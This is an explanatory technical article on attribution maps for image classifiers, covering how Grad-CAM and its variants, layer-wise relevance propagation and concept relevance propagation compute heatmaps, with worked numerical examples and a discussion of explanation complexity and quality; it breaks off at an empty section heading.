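# Concept relevance propagation and related attribution methods for image classifiers: how the maps are made and how many concepts an explanation needs

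## What attribution maps show and what they leave out

Attribution methods explain the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures. Given a photograph and a label, an attribution method scores each part of the photograph by how much it contributed to that label, and the scores form a heatmap over the picture. Two widely used methods, gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), produce one map per decision. A later method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), splits the LRP map into many maps, one for each internal feature of the network. These maps contain information that a single map lacks, but a mid-sized network can produce thousands of them for one photograph, too many for a person to read. Researchers have since tried to reduce the number, but it is difficult to know what the explanation loses as a result.

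### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A classifier turns those numbers into one score for each label it can assign. Most of the methods discussed here were developed for one type of classifier, the convolutional neural network, which computes the scores in successive stages called layers. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, distinguish three types of layer. Convolution and pooling layers extract features from the image, and fully connected layers turn those features into the final output.

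A convolution layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 5-by-5-pixel filter moving across a 32-by-32 colour image in their Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 numbers (5 × 5 × 3) by the 75 image values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is the filter's activation at that position. The filter fits into 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a 28-by-28 grid of activations, called a channel. Six filters produce six channels, which the next layer takes as input, just as the first layer took red, green and blue.

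After a convolution, the network usually applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be no more powerful than a single one. Pooling layers then shrink the channels, most often by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. With each layer, activations depend on a larger patch of the original image. After ten convolution layers with 3-by-3 filters, the patch is 21 pixels across, and pooling widens it much faster. First-layer filters tend to detect oriented edges and contrasting colours, as Li and colleagues show, and deeper ones tend to detect larger structures such as eyes or letters, which is why researchers hope to find recognisable concepts inside a network.

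At the end of the network, a fully connected layer combines the features into one number per label, the class score. The softmax function then converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each probability depends on the scores of all the labels, so the probability of one bird species can rise just because the score of another fell. For that reason, attribution methods commonly explain the class score rather than the probability.

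During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and calculates, for each number in every filter, how fast the error would grow if that number rose slightly. These rates of change are called gradients, and the program uses them to move each number a small step in the direction that lowers the error. After training, the same method can calculate how fast a class score would change if a given pixel or activation changed slightly, with the filters held fixed. Many attribution methods start from these class-score gradients.

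### Attribution maps

An attribution map is an array the size of the image that scores how much each pixel or region contributed to one output of the classifier. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a function that takes a classifier, an image and a label, and assigns a signed score to every image position. Positive scores mark evidence for the label and negative scores mark evidence against it. The definition does not require convolutions, and Stefani and colleagues apply it to convolutional networks, to vision transformers, which Li and colleagues say have taken over computer vision since 2021, and to a newer family of models called Mamba.

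The definition doesn't specify what "counted towards" means, and the two simplest methods measure it differently. Occlusion covers a region with a neutral value, runs the classifier again and records how far the class score drops. The gradient method leaves the image unchanged and computes how steeply the score would change with each pixel's value. Occlusion is much slower. Stefani and colleagues estimate that occluding an image pixel by pixel can take several hours, whereas the gradient needs one backward pass through the network, whatever the image size.

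Attribution methods can also give very different answers for the same decision. For example, suppose a toy classifier has a single input x and the score 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2 the score is 1, and small changes to x leave it at 1, so the gradient is zero. Setting x to 0 lowers the score to 0. Occlusion therefore attributes the whole score to x, and the gradient method attributes none of it. Both results are correct, because occlusion measures the effect of removing x and the gradient measures the effect of changing it slightly. Image classifiers contain many ReLUs like the one in this example, so two maps of the same decision can disagree for the same reason.

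Each of these maps explains one decision about one image, so it is a local explanation. A global explanation describes what the network has learned across a whole dataset. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) also uses this distinction. Averaging local maps over many images would not produce a useful global explanation, because an object such as a bird appears in different places in different photographs and the average would be blurred. Global explanations usually describe what individual channels respond to. In *activation maximization*, a program starts from an image and repeatedly alters its pixels to make a chosen channel's activation as high as possible. The finished picture shows what the channel responds to. A simpler variant selects the photographs in a dataset that activate the channel most. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in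 *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide for newcomers, that activation maximization gives insight into what a model has learned but does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions.

### "Where" and "what"

The bird photographs in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), the paper that introduced CRP, show the limit of a single local map. Bird species differ in form, texture and colour, but their heatmaps look almost identical because they tend to mark the head or upper body whatever the species. For a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, the map is brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. A reader who has only the map cannot tell whether the stripe's colour mattered, or its shape, or both. Any red patch might have had the same effect, or the classifier might have relied on the dark round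 eye, which cats and dogs also have.

So the map shows where the important pixels are, but the reader has to guess what the network detected there. In a method such as LRP, a pixel's score is a sum over everything the network detected at that point. If a pixel on the flicker's head scores 5, the redness may have contributed 4 and the stripe's shape 1, or the other way round, or the redness may have contributed 9 and the shape -4. The heatmap shows only the total, so the reader can't recover the parts from it. Ras and colleagues warn that practitioners can read the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, still describe many visual explanation methods as highlighting important pixels without linking them to meaningful concepts.

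Global explanations have the opposite problem. Activation maximization may show that a channel responds to red spots, but not whether that channel contributed to labelling a particular image of a flicker. CRP combines local and global explanations by computing a separate map for each channel in a given decision and pairing it with reference images, which are dataset images chosen to show what the channel is used for.

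Attribution maps do not show what feature the classifier used, and this matters most when classes look alike. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs such as the Bohemian waxwing and the cedar waxwing, which people often confuse. White stripes on the wing help to identify the Bohemian, and a yellow belly helps to identify the cedar. A heatmap that covers the front half of the bird in both cases does not explain why the classifier chose one over the other.

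### Complexity and quality

Researchers use the word "complexity" for two different quantities. Map complexity is how spread out the scores of a single map are. *Extremal Contours* (2025) measures it in two common ways, by entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly, and by sparseness, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the total. Explanation complexity is the number of maps or concepts in an explanation. Kondapaneni and colleagues use the word in this second sense, and by their count CRP yields about 8,000 maps for a single photograph on ResNet-34, a mid-sized convolutional network.

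A single Grad-CAM map has the lowest possible explanation complexity, but it may be a broad blur. CRP's maps are often tight and easy to read one at a time, but there are thousands of them. Kondapaneni and colleagues object to the single map because it lumps independent features together, and to CRP because it exceeds what they call the human "perception budget". They base the size of that budget on a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, which put the limit at about seven items. Miller was not testing heatmaps, so the figure is a rule of thumb here.

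Low map complexity also does not guarantee a map that people can use. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give the example of an aerial image labelled "forest" in which trees cover nearly everything. An occlusion map marked the forest evenly, which is correct and easy to read, but its sparseness was only 0.08. An LRP map of the same image concentrated on one small area and got a much better score of 0.47, though Klotz and colleagues call it compact but misleading. The metric is based on the assumption that a class can be recognized from a few distinctive pixels, which is true for many photographs of objects but not for a forest.

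The "quality" of an explanation can mean at least three things. One is faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what the model computes. Researchers often test it by removing the pixels that the map marks as important and checking whether the class score falls.

Another meaning is overlap with features that experts have marked. Kondapaneni and colleagues hired an annotator to outline two to four identifying features per species, taken from an expert birding guide, in 300 photographs of five species. They then measured how much each method's maps overlapped the outlines. Stefani and colleagues make a related comparison with where people looked, using eye-tracking data. When a class fills the whole image, as the forest nearly does, every map falls inside the marked region, and Klotz and colleagues show that a localization score can then reach its maximum whatever the map looks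 like.

The last meaning is how well people do a task using an explanation. An experimenter might show them an explanation, ask whether the classifier relied on a black frame around the picture, and count the right answers.

An explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cedar waxwings partly by the thin branches they perch on. A faithful map would mark the branch, but it would score lower on overlap because no expert outlined a branch. Kondapaneni and colleagues found one group of cedar waxwing maps that matched none of the outlined features, and they connected it with a line in the birding guide about the birds' habit of perching at the tips of thin branches. They also concede that nothing guarantees that a network uses the features people use. A low overlap score may therefore mean that the explanation is bad, or that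 it is a good explanation of a network that uses different features.

The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) sorts explanation quality into twelve properties and advises balancing completeness against compactness and correctness. *NObSP* (2026) reports several metrics side by side, arguing that no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods.

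The claim that simpler explanations lose little quality therefore means nothing until both "simpler" and "quality" are defined. Kondapaneni and colleagues define both, and report that their method needs only a thirtieth as many maps as CRP, with a "slight reduction in explanation quality". They measure complexity by the number of maps, which is ten for their method and 300 for CRP, and those 300 were already selected from about 8,000. They measure quality by overlap, searching all the maps for the best match to each outlined feature. This score tends to favour large collections, because adding a map can improve the best match but cannot worsen it, so ten maps that score close to 300 have done well. But the score does not measure faithfulness, since ten maps could match every outlined feature and still account for only a small part of the class score.

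### The choices in order

To explain a classifier's decision, one must first choose a method, which defines what "counted towards" the decision means, and then a layer. Channels in deep layers tend to respond to meaningful things but locate them coarsely, while early layers are sharp but mostly respond to edges and colours. In the ResNet-34 in Kondapaneni and colleagues' study, for example, the last convolution layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 cells for an image 448 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

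Next, the practitioner must decide which unit counts as a concept. CRP treats each channel as one, but a feature may be spread over several channels, and other methods allow for that. Elisha and colleagues represent a concept as a vector. Kondapaneni and colleagues merge CRP's maps by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by combinations of a few non-negative components.

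The next step after that is choosing how many concepts to show, and the last is the test, although its results can change which number seems right. When Kondapaneni and colleagues varied the number of components, overlap with the experts' features improved for most species up to about 25 components and then declined. They kept ten because it is closer to Miller's seven.

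## Making a map with Grad-CAM and its variants

Grad-CAM builds its map from the channels of one convolution layer. Each channel is a small grid showing where one filter responded. Grad-CAM weights the channels by their importance for a class, adds them up and stretches the result over the photograph. Its variants mostly differ in how they set the weights, and this choice can determine which part of the picture the map highlights.

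### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced for networks that end with global average pooling and a single fully connected layer. The pooling step averages each channel of the last convolution layer over all its positions. To score a class, the fully connected layer multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the products. If a "red spot" channel averages 0.3 and its weight for the flicker class is 2, it contributes 0.6 to the flicker score.

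Since these steps involve only multiplication and addition, one can multiply each channel by its weight first, add the channels cell by cell, and take the average last without changing the score. The grid produced just before averaging is the CAM map, which shows how much each position contributed to the score. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

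Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, so CAM did not apply to them. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with global average pooling and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The map also explained the altered network, not the original one.

### The Grad-CAM procedure

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got around this by using gradients in place of the learned weights. The procedure has six steps:

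1. Choose a convolution layer, usually the last, and run the image through the network to get the layer's channels.
2. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its score, before softmax, with respect to every activation in those channels.
3. Average the gradients over all positions of each channel. This average is the channel's weight.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels cell by cell.
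5. Apply ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1.

Let y be the class score, A_k(i, j) the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and Z the number of cells in a channel. Then the weight of channel k and the map are:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

In a network of the kind CAM requires, the gradient at every cell of a channel equals the channel's learned weight divided by Z. The average gradient is therefore the same value, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map up to a constant factor, which rescaling removes (CAM maps normally go through the same clean-up). In other networks the gradients vary from cell to cell, and averaging them is a simplification because it treats a channel as equally important wherever it responds.

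Grad-CAM needs no retraining and takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to examine a classifier that they had trained to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. The classifier got only 82% right on new test images. The Grad-CAM maps centred on faces and hairstyles, but the researchers had to check the training pictures to establish that the problem was gender. In those pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

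### What averaging the gradients loses

A layer with two channels of 2 by 2 cells is enough to show how the averaging can go wrong.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 2, gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Channel 1's gradients average 0.5 and channel 2's average −0.25. Grad-CAM therefore scores the top left 0.5 × 4 = 2 and each right-hand cell −0.25 × 2 = −0.5. The bottom left gets 0. ReLU sets the negative scores to 0, so the map is bright only at the top left.

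But channel 1's gradient at the top left is 0, so a small change to the activation there would not affect the class score. The positive average comes entirely from the other three cells, where channel 1 has an activation of 0. A red-spot filter could produce these values if red spots raised the score everywhere except in the top left corner, and the only red spot in the photograph was in that corner.

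Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, raised this objection and proposed leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell and then adds the channels. In the example, the top left scores 4 × 0 = 0 and the right-hand cells still score −0.5 each. If a single fully connected layer follows these channels, the result is exact, because the gradients are that layer's weights and the class score is the sum of the four cells plus a constant. Here the sum is −1, and the HiResCAM map is blank after ReLU. This is correct, since nothing in this layer raised the score.

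The objection does not arise for networks that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, as long as the map comes from the last convolution layer. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among these networks, and for them CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. To compare the methods, they had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can differ on networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, but neither comes with a guarantee there. HiResCAM's proof therefore covers a fairly narrow group of networks beyond those where Grad-CAM was already fine.

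Some networks used in medicine fall into that group. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) extends the proof to AxialNet, a network that analyses a chest scan slice by slice. Draelos and Carin show two lung abnormalities for which Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scans, highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network in the mistaken belief that it relied on areas outside the lungs.

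On ordinary photographs, the two maps often differ in size. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the modified ResNet-34, and for most classes they more often judged the Grad-CAM map larger and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn object outlines (31.8% against 29.1%). Draelos and Carin do not count this in its favour, since a network may rely on things outside the object.

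### Other ways to weight the channels

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Grad-CAM++* that the averaging also favours channels that respond over a large area. Suppose a photograph contains three objects of the same class, and each activates a different channel, covering 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid. If activation and gradient are both 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest object almost vanishes from the map.

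Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. The coefficients in this sum depend on second and third derivatives, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues first pass the class score through an exponential function, which makes those derivatives easy to compute. Ideally all three channels would get the same weight. Their formula gives weights of about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, up to a common factor, which are much closer to equal than 15 to 4 to 2. But each channel still has only one weight. In the 2-by-2 example, channel 1 gets about 0.42 and channel 2 gets 0, because its gradients are all negative, so the map again shows only the top left cell.

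XGrad-CAM also keeps one weight per channel, but it averages the gradients in proportion to the channel's activation in each cell, according to the formula in *Cluster-CAM* (2023). Channel 1 is active only at the top left, where its gradient is 0, so its weight is 0 and the false spot disappears. The method can still put evidence in the wrong place. If a channel had an activation of 4 in two cells, with a gradient of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, XGrad-CAM would score both cells 2, whereas multiplying the gradient by the activation in each cell would give 4 and 0.

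LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight, using the positive gradients at individual positions (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*). It is similar to HiResCAM, except that it drops negative gradients before adding the channels. If one channel contributes 3 at a cell and another contributes −3, HiResCAM gives 0 and LayerCAM gives 3. A LayerCAM map can therefore show evidence for a class where the evidence against it was just as strong.

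The table gives each method's scores for the 2-by-2 example before the final ReLU. The bottom left cell is 0 throughout.

| Method | What multiplies each activation | Top left | Each right-hand cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | the channel's average gradient | 2 | −0.5 |
| HiResCAM | the gradient at that cell | 0 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | a weighted sum of the channel's positive gradients | 1.67 (up to a scale factor) | 0 |
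| XGrad-CAM | the channel's average gradient, weighted by activation | 0 | −0.5 |
| LayerCAM | the gradient at that cell, if positive | 0 | 0 |

FullGrad is missing from the table because it needs information from the whole network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, also discuss the toy classifier 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its score at x = 2, where the gradient is zero, comes entirely from the constant 1 at the front. Every filter in a network adds a similar constant, called a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that in a network with ReLUs the class score is exactly the sum of all the input values and biases, each multiplied by its gradient.

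They also prove that a map that assigns values only to the inputs cannot, in general, both account for the whole score and stay the same throughout a region where the network behaves like a linear function. With D inputs, that function has D slopes and a constant, which is one more number than the map can hold.

A filter applies its bias at every position, so the bias terms form a grid, just as the activations do. FullGrad enlarges these grids and adds them up over all layers, together with the map for the input, so the user doesn't have to choose a layer. Because it takes absolute values and rescales each grid before adding, the finished map, which Srinivas and Fleuret themselves call approximate, no longer adds up to the class score and mixes evidence for the class with evidence against it.

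### Layer, enlargement and ReLU

The other methods require choosing a layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. They found that maps of a "tiger cat" got steadily worse at earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. One likely reason is that an edge channel in an early layer is active on both the cat and the sofa behind it, so the channel's single weight raises or lowers both.

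Giving each cell of a feature map its own weight can separate a cat from a sofa in the same image. This lets Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, combine maps from several layers, taking the rough location from deep layers and fine detail from shallow ones. HiResCAM can also be used on earlier layers, but its guarantee doesn't hold there. In ResNets, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree only at the last layer, so the choice of layer matters. Eshghi and colleagues want every paper to report the layer, the exact score being explained and any rescaling or thresholds, since published maps are otherwise hard to compare.

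The last layer's grid is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this is why Grad-CAM missed some bicycles, whose frames are very thin. A finer grid can make the classifier less accurate. Zhou and colleagues removed the last convolution layers of GoogLeNet to get 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, then retrained it. The new network failed to locate the object in 43.0% of images, down from 49.3%, but its classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Both rates are counted over the network's five best guesses.

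Enlarging the grid makes it look more detailed than it is. Grad-CAM uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. If the map from the 2-by-2 example, with 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, is enlarged to 4 by 4 pixels, a common form of this interpolation turns the top row into 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0. The third pixel now has a value of 0.25, even though it lies in the top right cell, which had a negative score. The soft edges of a Grad-CAM heatmap come from this step and contain no information about the network, but they make the map easier to look at. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) notes that enlarged maps have more connected areas than the scattered dots of pixel gradients, but get blurrier as the grid gets smaller.

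Placing the grid over the photograph also assumes that each cell describes the pixels underneath it, although cells in deep layers depend on a much wider patch. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust" but accepts it as roughly right for convolutional networks, which preserve the layout of the image from layer to layer. HiResCAM's guarantee likewise applies only to cells of the last layer, not to pixels.

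To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a pixel-level map from another method, guided backpropagation. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes on a tiger cat and leaves out the dog next to it. Draelos and Carin point to later tests that plain Grad-CAM passed but Guided Grad-CAM failed, because it produced convincing pictures even for networks with randomized weights.

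ReLU removes all the evidence against the class. This helps locate the object. In one test by Selvaraju and colleagues, leaving out ReLU raised the localization error from 59.65% to 74.98%. They explain that negative cells often belong to other classes in the picture. Those cells may be useful to someone who wants to know why the network gave two birds similar scores. Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging recovers them. In the 2-by-2 example, this gives each right-hand cell a score of 0.5 and removes the top left.

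Rescaling each map so that its brightest cell is 1 also removes information about the overall strength of support, so a weakly supported class can look as convincing as a strongly supported one. A raw CAM map sums to the class score, up to a constant factor, but after ReLU and rescaling it no longer does.

### CAM methods in 2025 and 2026

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers that propose or analyse CAM methods, and still recommend Grad-CAM and its close variants as the fastest and most convenient tools for a first look at a network. Medical imaging is a major use of CAM methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) treats them as one of four main groups of visual explanation, alongside gradient, perturbation and attention methods. Some researchers prefer LayerCAM when the relevant features are small. *VR-FuseNet* (2025) applies LayerCAM to photographs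 of the retina, in a classifier for diabetic eye disease, because the method combines deep and shallow layers.

Many of the reviewed papers use the maps to train a second network rather than to explain decisions. The maps serve as rough object outlines, so the network can learn to mark objects pixel by pixel without people drawing the outlines by hand. For this purpose, a map that covers the whole object is better than one that covers only what the classifier used, so the tendency of Grad-CAM maps to spread out is an advantage. A method that works well for this training may be a poor choice for explaining a decision.

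Finer-CAM, one of the newer methods in the review, explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes instead of a single class score. To explain a Bohemian waxwing, it would take gradients of the Bohemian waxwing score minus the cedar waxwing score. A channel for the crest, which both birds have, would raise both scores and largely cancel out, while a channel for white wing stripes would remain. Eshghi and colleagues report that this improved localization on birds and cars, but it works best when the comparison class looks similar.

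Other methods make maps for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The text takes the place of the class, so the map can change with the wording. Some recent methods also use outlines from a separate segmentation model. Eshghi and colleagues warn that such a map partly reflects the segmentation model rather than the classifier being explained.

Vision transformers need more adjustment. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Laid out in their original order, the tokens form a grid that can stand in for the channels of a convolution layer. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), for example, applies Grad-CAM and LayerCAM to a transformer-based classifier that detects aphids. But each transformer layer mixes information between patches, however far apart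 they are, through a mechanism called attention. By the last layer, a token may contain much information from elsewhere in the picture, which makes it harder to justify laying the grid over the photograph.

Attention weights can be displayed as a map of how strongly each token drew on the others, but Eshghi and colleagues argue that a token can receive a lot of attention and still matter little for the final class. They describe an alternative by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which starts from the output and passes relevance back through the attention layers to the image patches, and is meant to keep the total relevance the same at every step.

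## Making a map with layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the class score through every layer to the pixels, whereas Grad-CAM stops at one convolution layer and enlarges the coarse grid it computes there. LRP divides the score among the neurons of the last hidden layer according to how much each contributed, then divides those shares among the neurons one layer down, and so on. A neuron here is one cell of a channel, or one number in a fully connected layer. Its share of the score is its relevance, and the relevances of the pixels form the map.

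### Passing a score back

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by constraints instead of a single formula. The output's relevance is the class score. Every other neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above, and each neuron passes all of its relevance to the neurons that feed it. Every layer therefore has the same total relevance, a property called conservation.

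Many ways of dividing the score conserve the total, but some are useless. Bach and colleagues describe one, for a simple linear classifier, that gives every input relevance of the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against the label the classifier chose. They get more sensible results by dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions neurons made when the network classified the image. A neuron's contribution to the next one is its activation times the weight of the connection.

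A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to follow the procedure:

x1 = 1, x2 = 2

h1 = x1 + x2 = 3

h2 = 2·x1 − 0.5·x2 = 1

output = 2·h1 + h2 = 7

It has no biases. It has no ReLUs either, though they would change nothing for these inputs because h1 and h2 are both positive. LRP passes the 7 back as follows:

1. h1 contributed 2 × 3 = 6 to the output and h2 contributed 1, so their relevances are 6 and 1.
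2. x1 contributed 1 to h1 and x2 contributed 2. Of h1's relevance of 6, x1 therefore gets 2 and x2 gets 4.
3. x1 contributed 2 to h2 and x2 contributed −1. Of h2's relevance of 1, x1 gets 2 and x2 gets −1.
4. In total, x1 gets 2 + 2 = 4 and x2 gets 4 − 1 = 3, which add up to 7.

The hidden neurons get relevances along the way, and concept relevance propagation later uses these to split the map by channel.

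For a real image, practitioners usually add the relevances of a pixel's three colour values to get one score. The map needs no enlarging, and computing it takes about as long as one forward and one backward pass. Scores can be positive or negative. When Bach and colleagues trained an older type of classifier to detect polygons, pixels near polygons scored above zero and pixels near circles scored slightly below.

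Because the scores are shares of a total, they can be added up over a region. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compared the relevance inside and outside the box around each object for 20 kinds of object. Most of it lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but much more lay outside for chairs and sofas, which suggests that the network relied on the rest of the room.

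*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out that conservation is exact only without biases. If h1 had a bias of 1, its activation would be 4. The inputs would contribute 3 of that 4, so they would get three quarters of h1's relevance, and the rest would go to the bias. With a bias of −1, the activation would be 2, and the inputs would get one and a half times h1's relevance.

### The propagation rules

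The basic rule, LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. When contributions nearly cancel, the inputs can receive scores much larger than the relevance being divided. Suppose a neuron receives 100 from one input and −99 from another, so its activation is 1. If its relevance is also 1, LRP-0 gives the inputs scores of 100 and −99. These still add up to 1, but both large scores pass down to the next layer. In a deep network this happens many times, which makes the map noisy.

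The other rules limit this effect in different ways. In the formulas below, a_i is the activation of neuron i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the layer above, and z_ij = a_i·w_ij is its contribution to neuron j. z_j is the sum of all contributions to neuron j plus its bias, and R_j is the relevance of neuron j. A superscript plus or minus keeps only the positive or negative part of a number. The last two columns give the results for the small network.

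| Rule | Relevance of neuron i | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (LRP-0) | Σ_j z_ij / z_j · R_j | 4 | 3 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | Σ_j a_i(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺) · R_j | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | Σ_j (α·z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β·z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) · R_j | 4 | 3 |
| Z-plus | Σ_j a_i·w_ij⁺ / Σ_k a_k·w_kj⁺ · R_j | 3 | 4 |

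The epsilon rule makes every denominator slightly larger. A neuron whose contributions nearly cancel has a small z_j, so it loses much of its relevance, while a neuron with a large z_j loses little. With ε = 1, h2 passes on only half of its relevance and h1 passes on three quarters. The rest is lost, so the inputs receive only 4.375 of the original 7. They receive equal amounts, and with any larger ε, x2 would receive more. In practice, ε is normally much smaller than 1.

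The alpha-beta rule divides relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron that received 100 and −99 passes back 2 and −1 instead of 100 and −99. The total relevance stays the same only if α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so the setting that later papers call β = 1 is β = −1 in theirs. The rule is meant for neurons with contributions of both signs. With α = 2, it would double the relevance of h1, which has only positive contributions. In the table, such neurons pass on their relevance unchanged.

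With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. For activations that are never negative, such as those after a ReLU, this is the z-plus rule. In the small network, it gives all of h2's relevance to x1 and none to x2, so x1 gets 3 and x2 gets 4, which reverses their order under the basic rule. Setting x1 to zero would lower the output by 4, and setting x2 to zero would lower it by 3. The basic rule matches these effects here. The z-plus rule gives a cleaner map but doesn't match them, because it ignores x2's negative contribution to h2. Critics also say that rules of this kind make the map depend too little on the network's upper layers.

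The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance. It is the same as the basic rule when γ = 0 and approaches z-plus as γ grows. In the small network, the inputs receive equal relevance at γ = 0.5.

### Different rules for different layers

Practitioners rarely use one rule for the whole network. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the top of a network, and the epsilon rule for fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions. They recommend the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the many convolution layers below, where it is hard to separate the positive or negative effect of each pixel, because favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of pixels that act together.

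The lowest layer needs its own rule because its inputs are pixels and not ReLU outputs. A black pixel with the value 0 contributes 0 whatever its weight, so the basic rule always gives it no relevance, even if the network has recognised a black object. The z-B rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h, and replaces each contribution by

x_i·w_ij − l·w_ij⁺ − h·w_ij⁻

If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the weight is −2, a black pixel now contributes 2, because a white pixel in its place would have lowered the neuron's weighted sum by 2. The flat rule, another option for the lowest layers, divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs and so gives a coarser map.

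Papers combine the propagation rules in different ways. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a combination that Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed as "best practice". It uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the epsilon rule near the output, gamma in the middle and z-B near the input.

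The best setting also depends on the network. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) divided a single network into four groups of layers and tried six values of γ in each, for a total of 1,296 combinations. The best combination depended on which measure of quality they used. To reproduce a paper's LRP maps, readers therefore need to know which settings were used.

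### When LRP equals gradient times input

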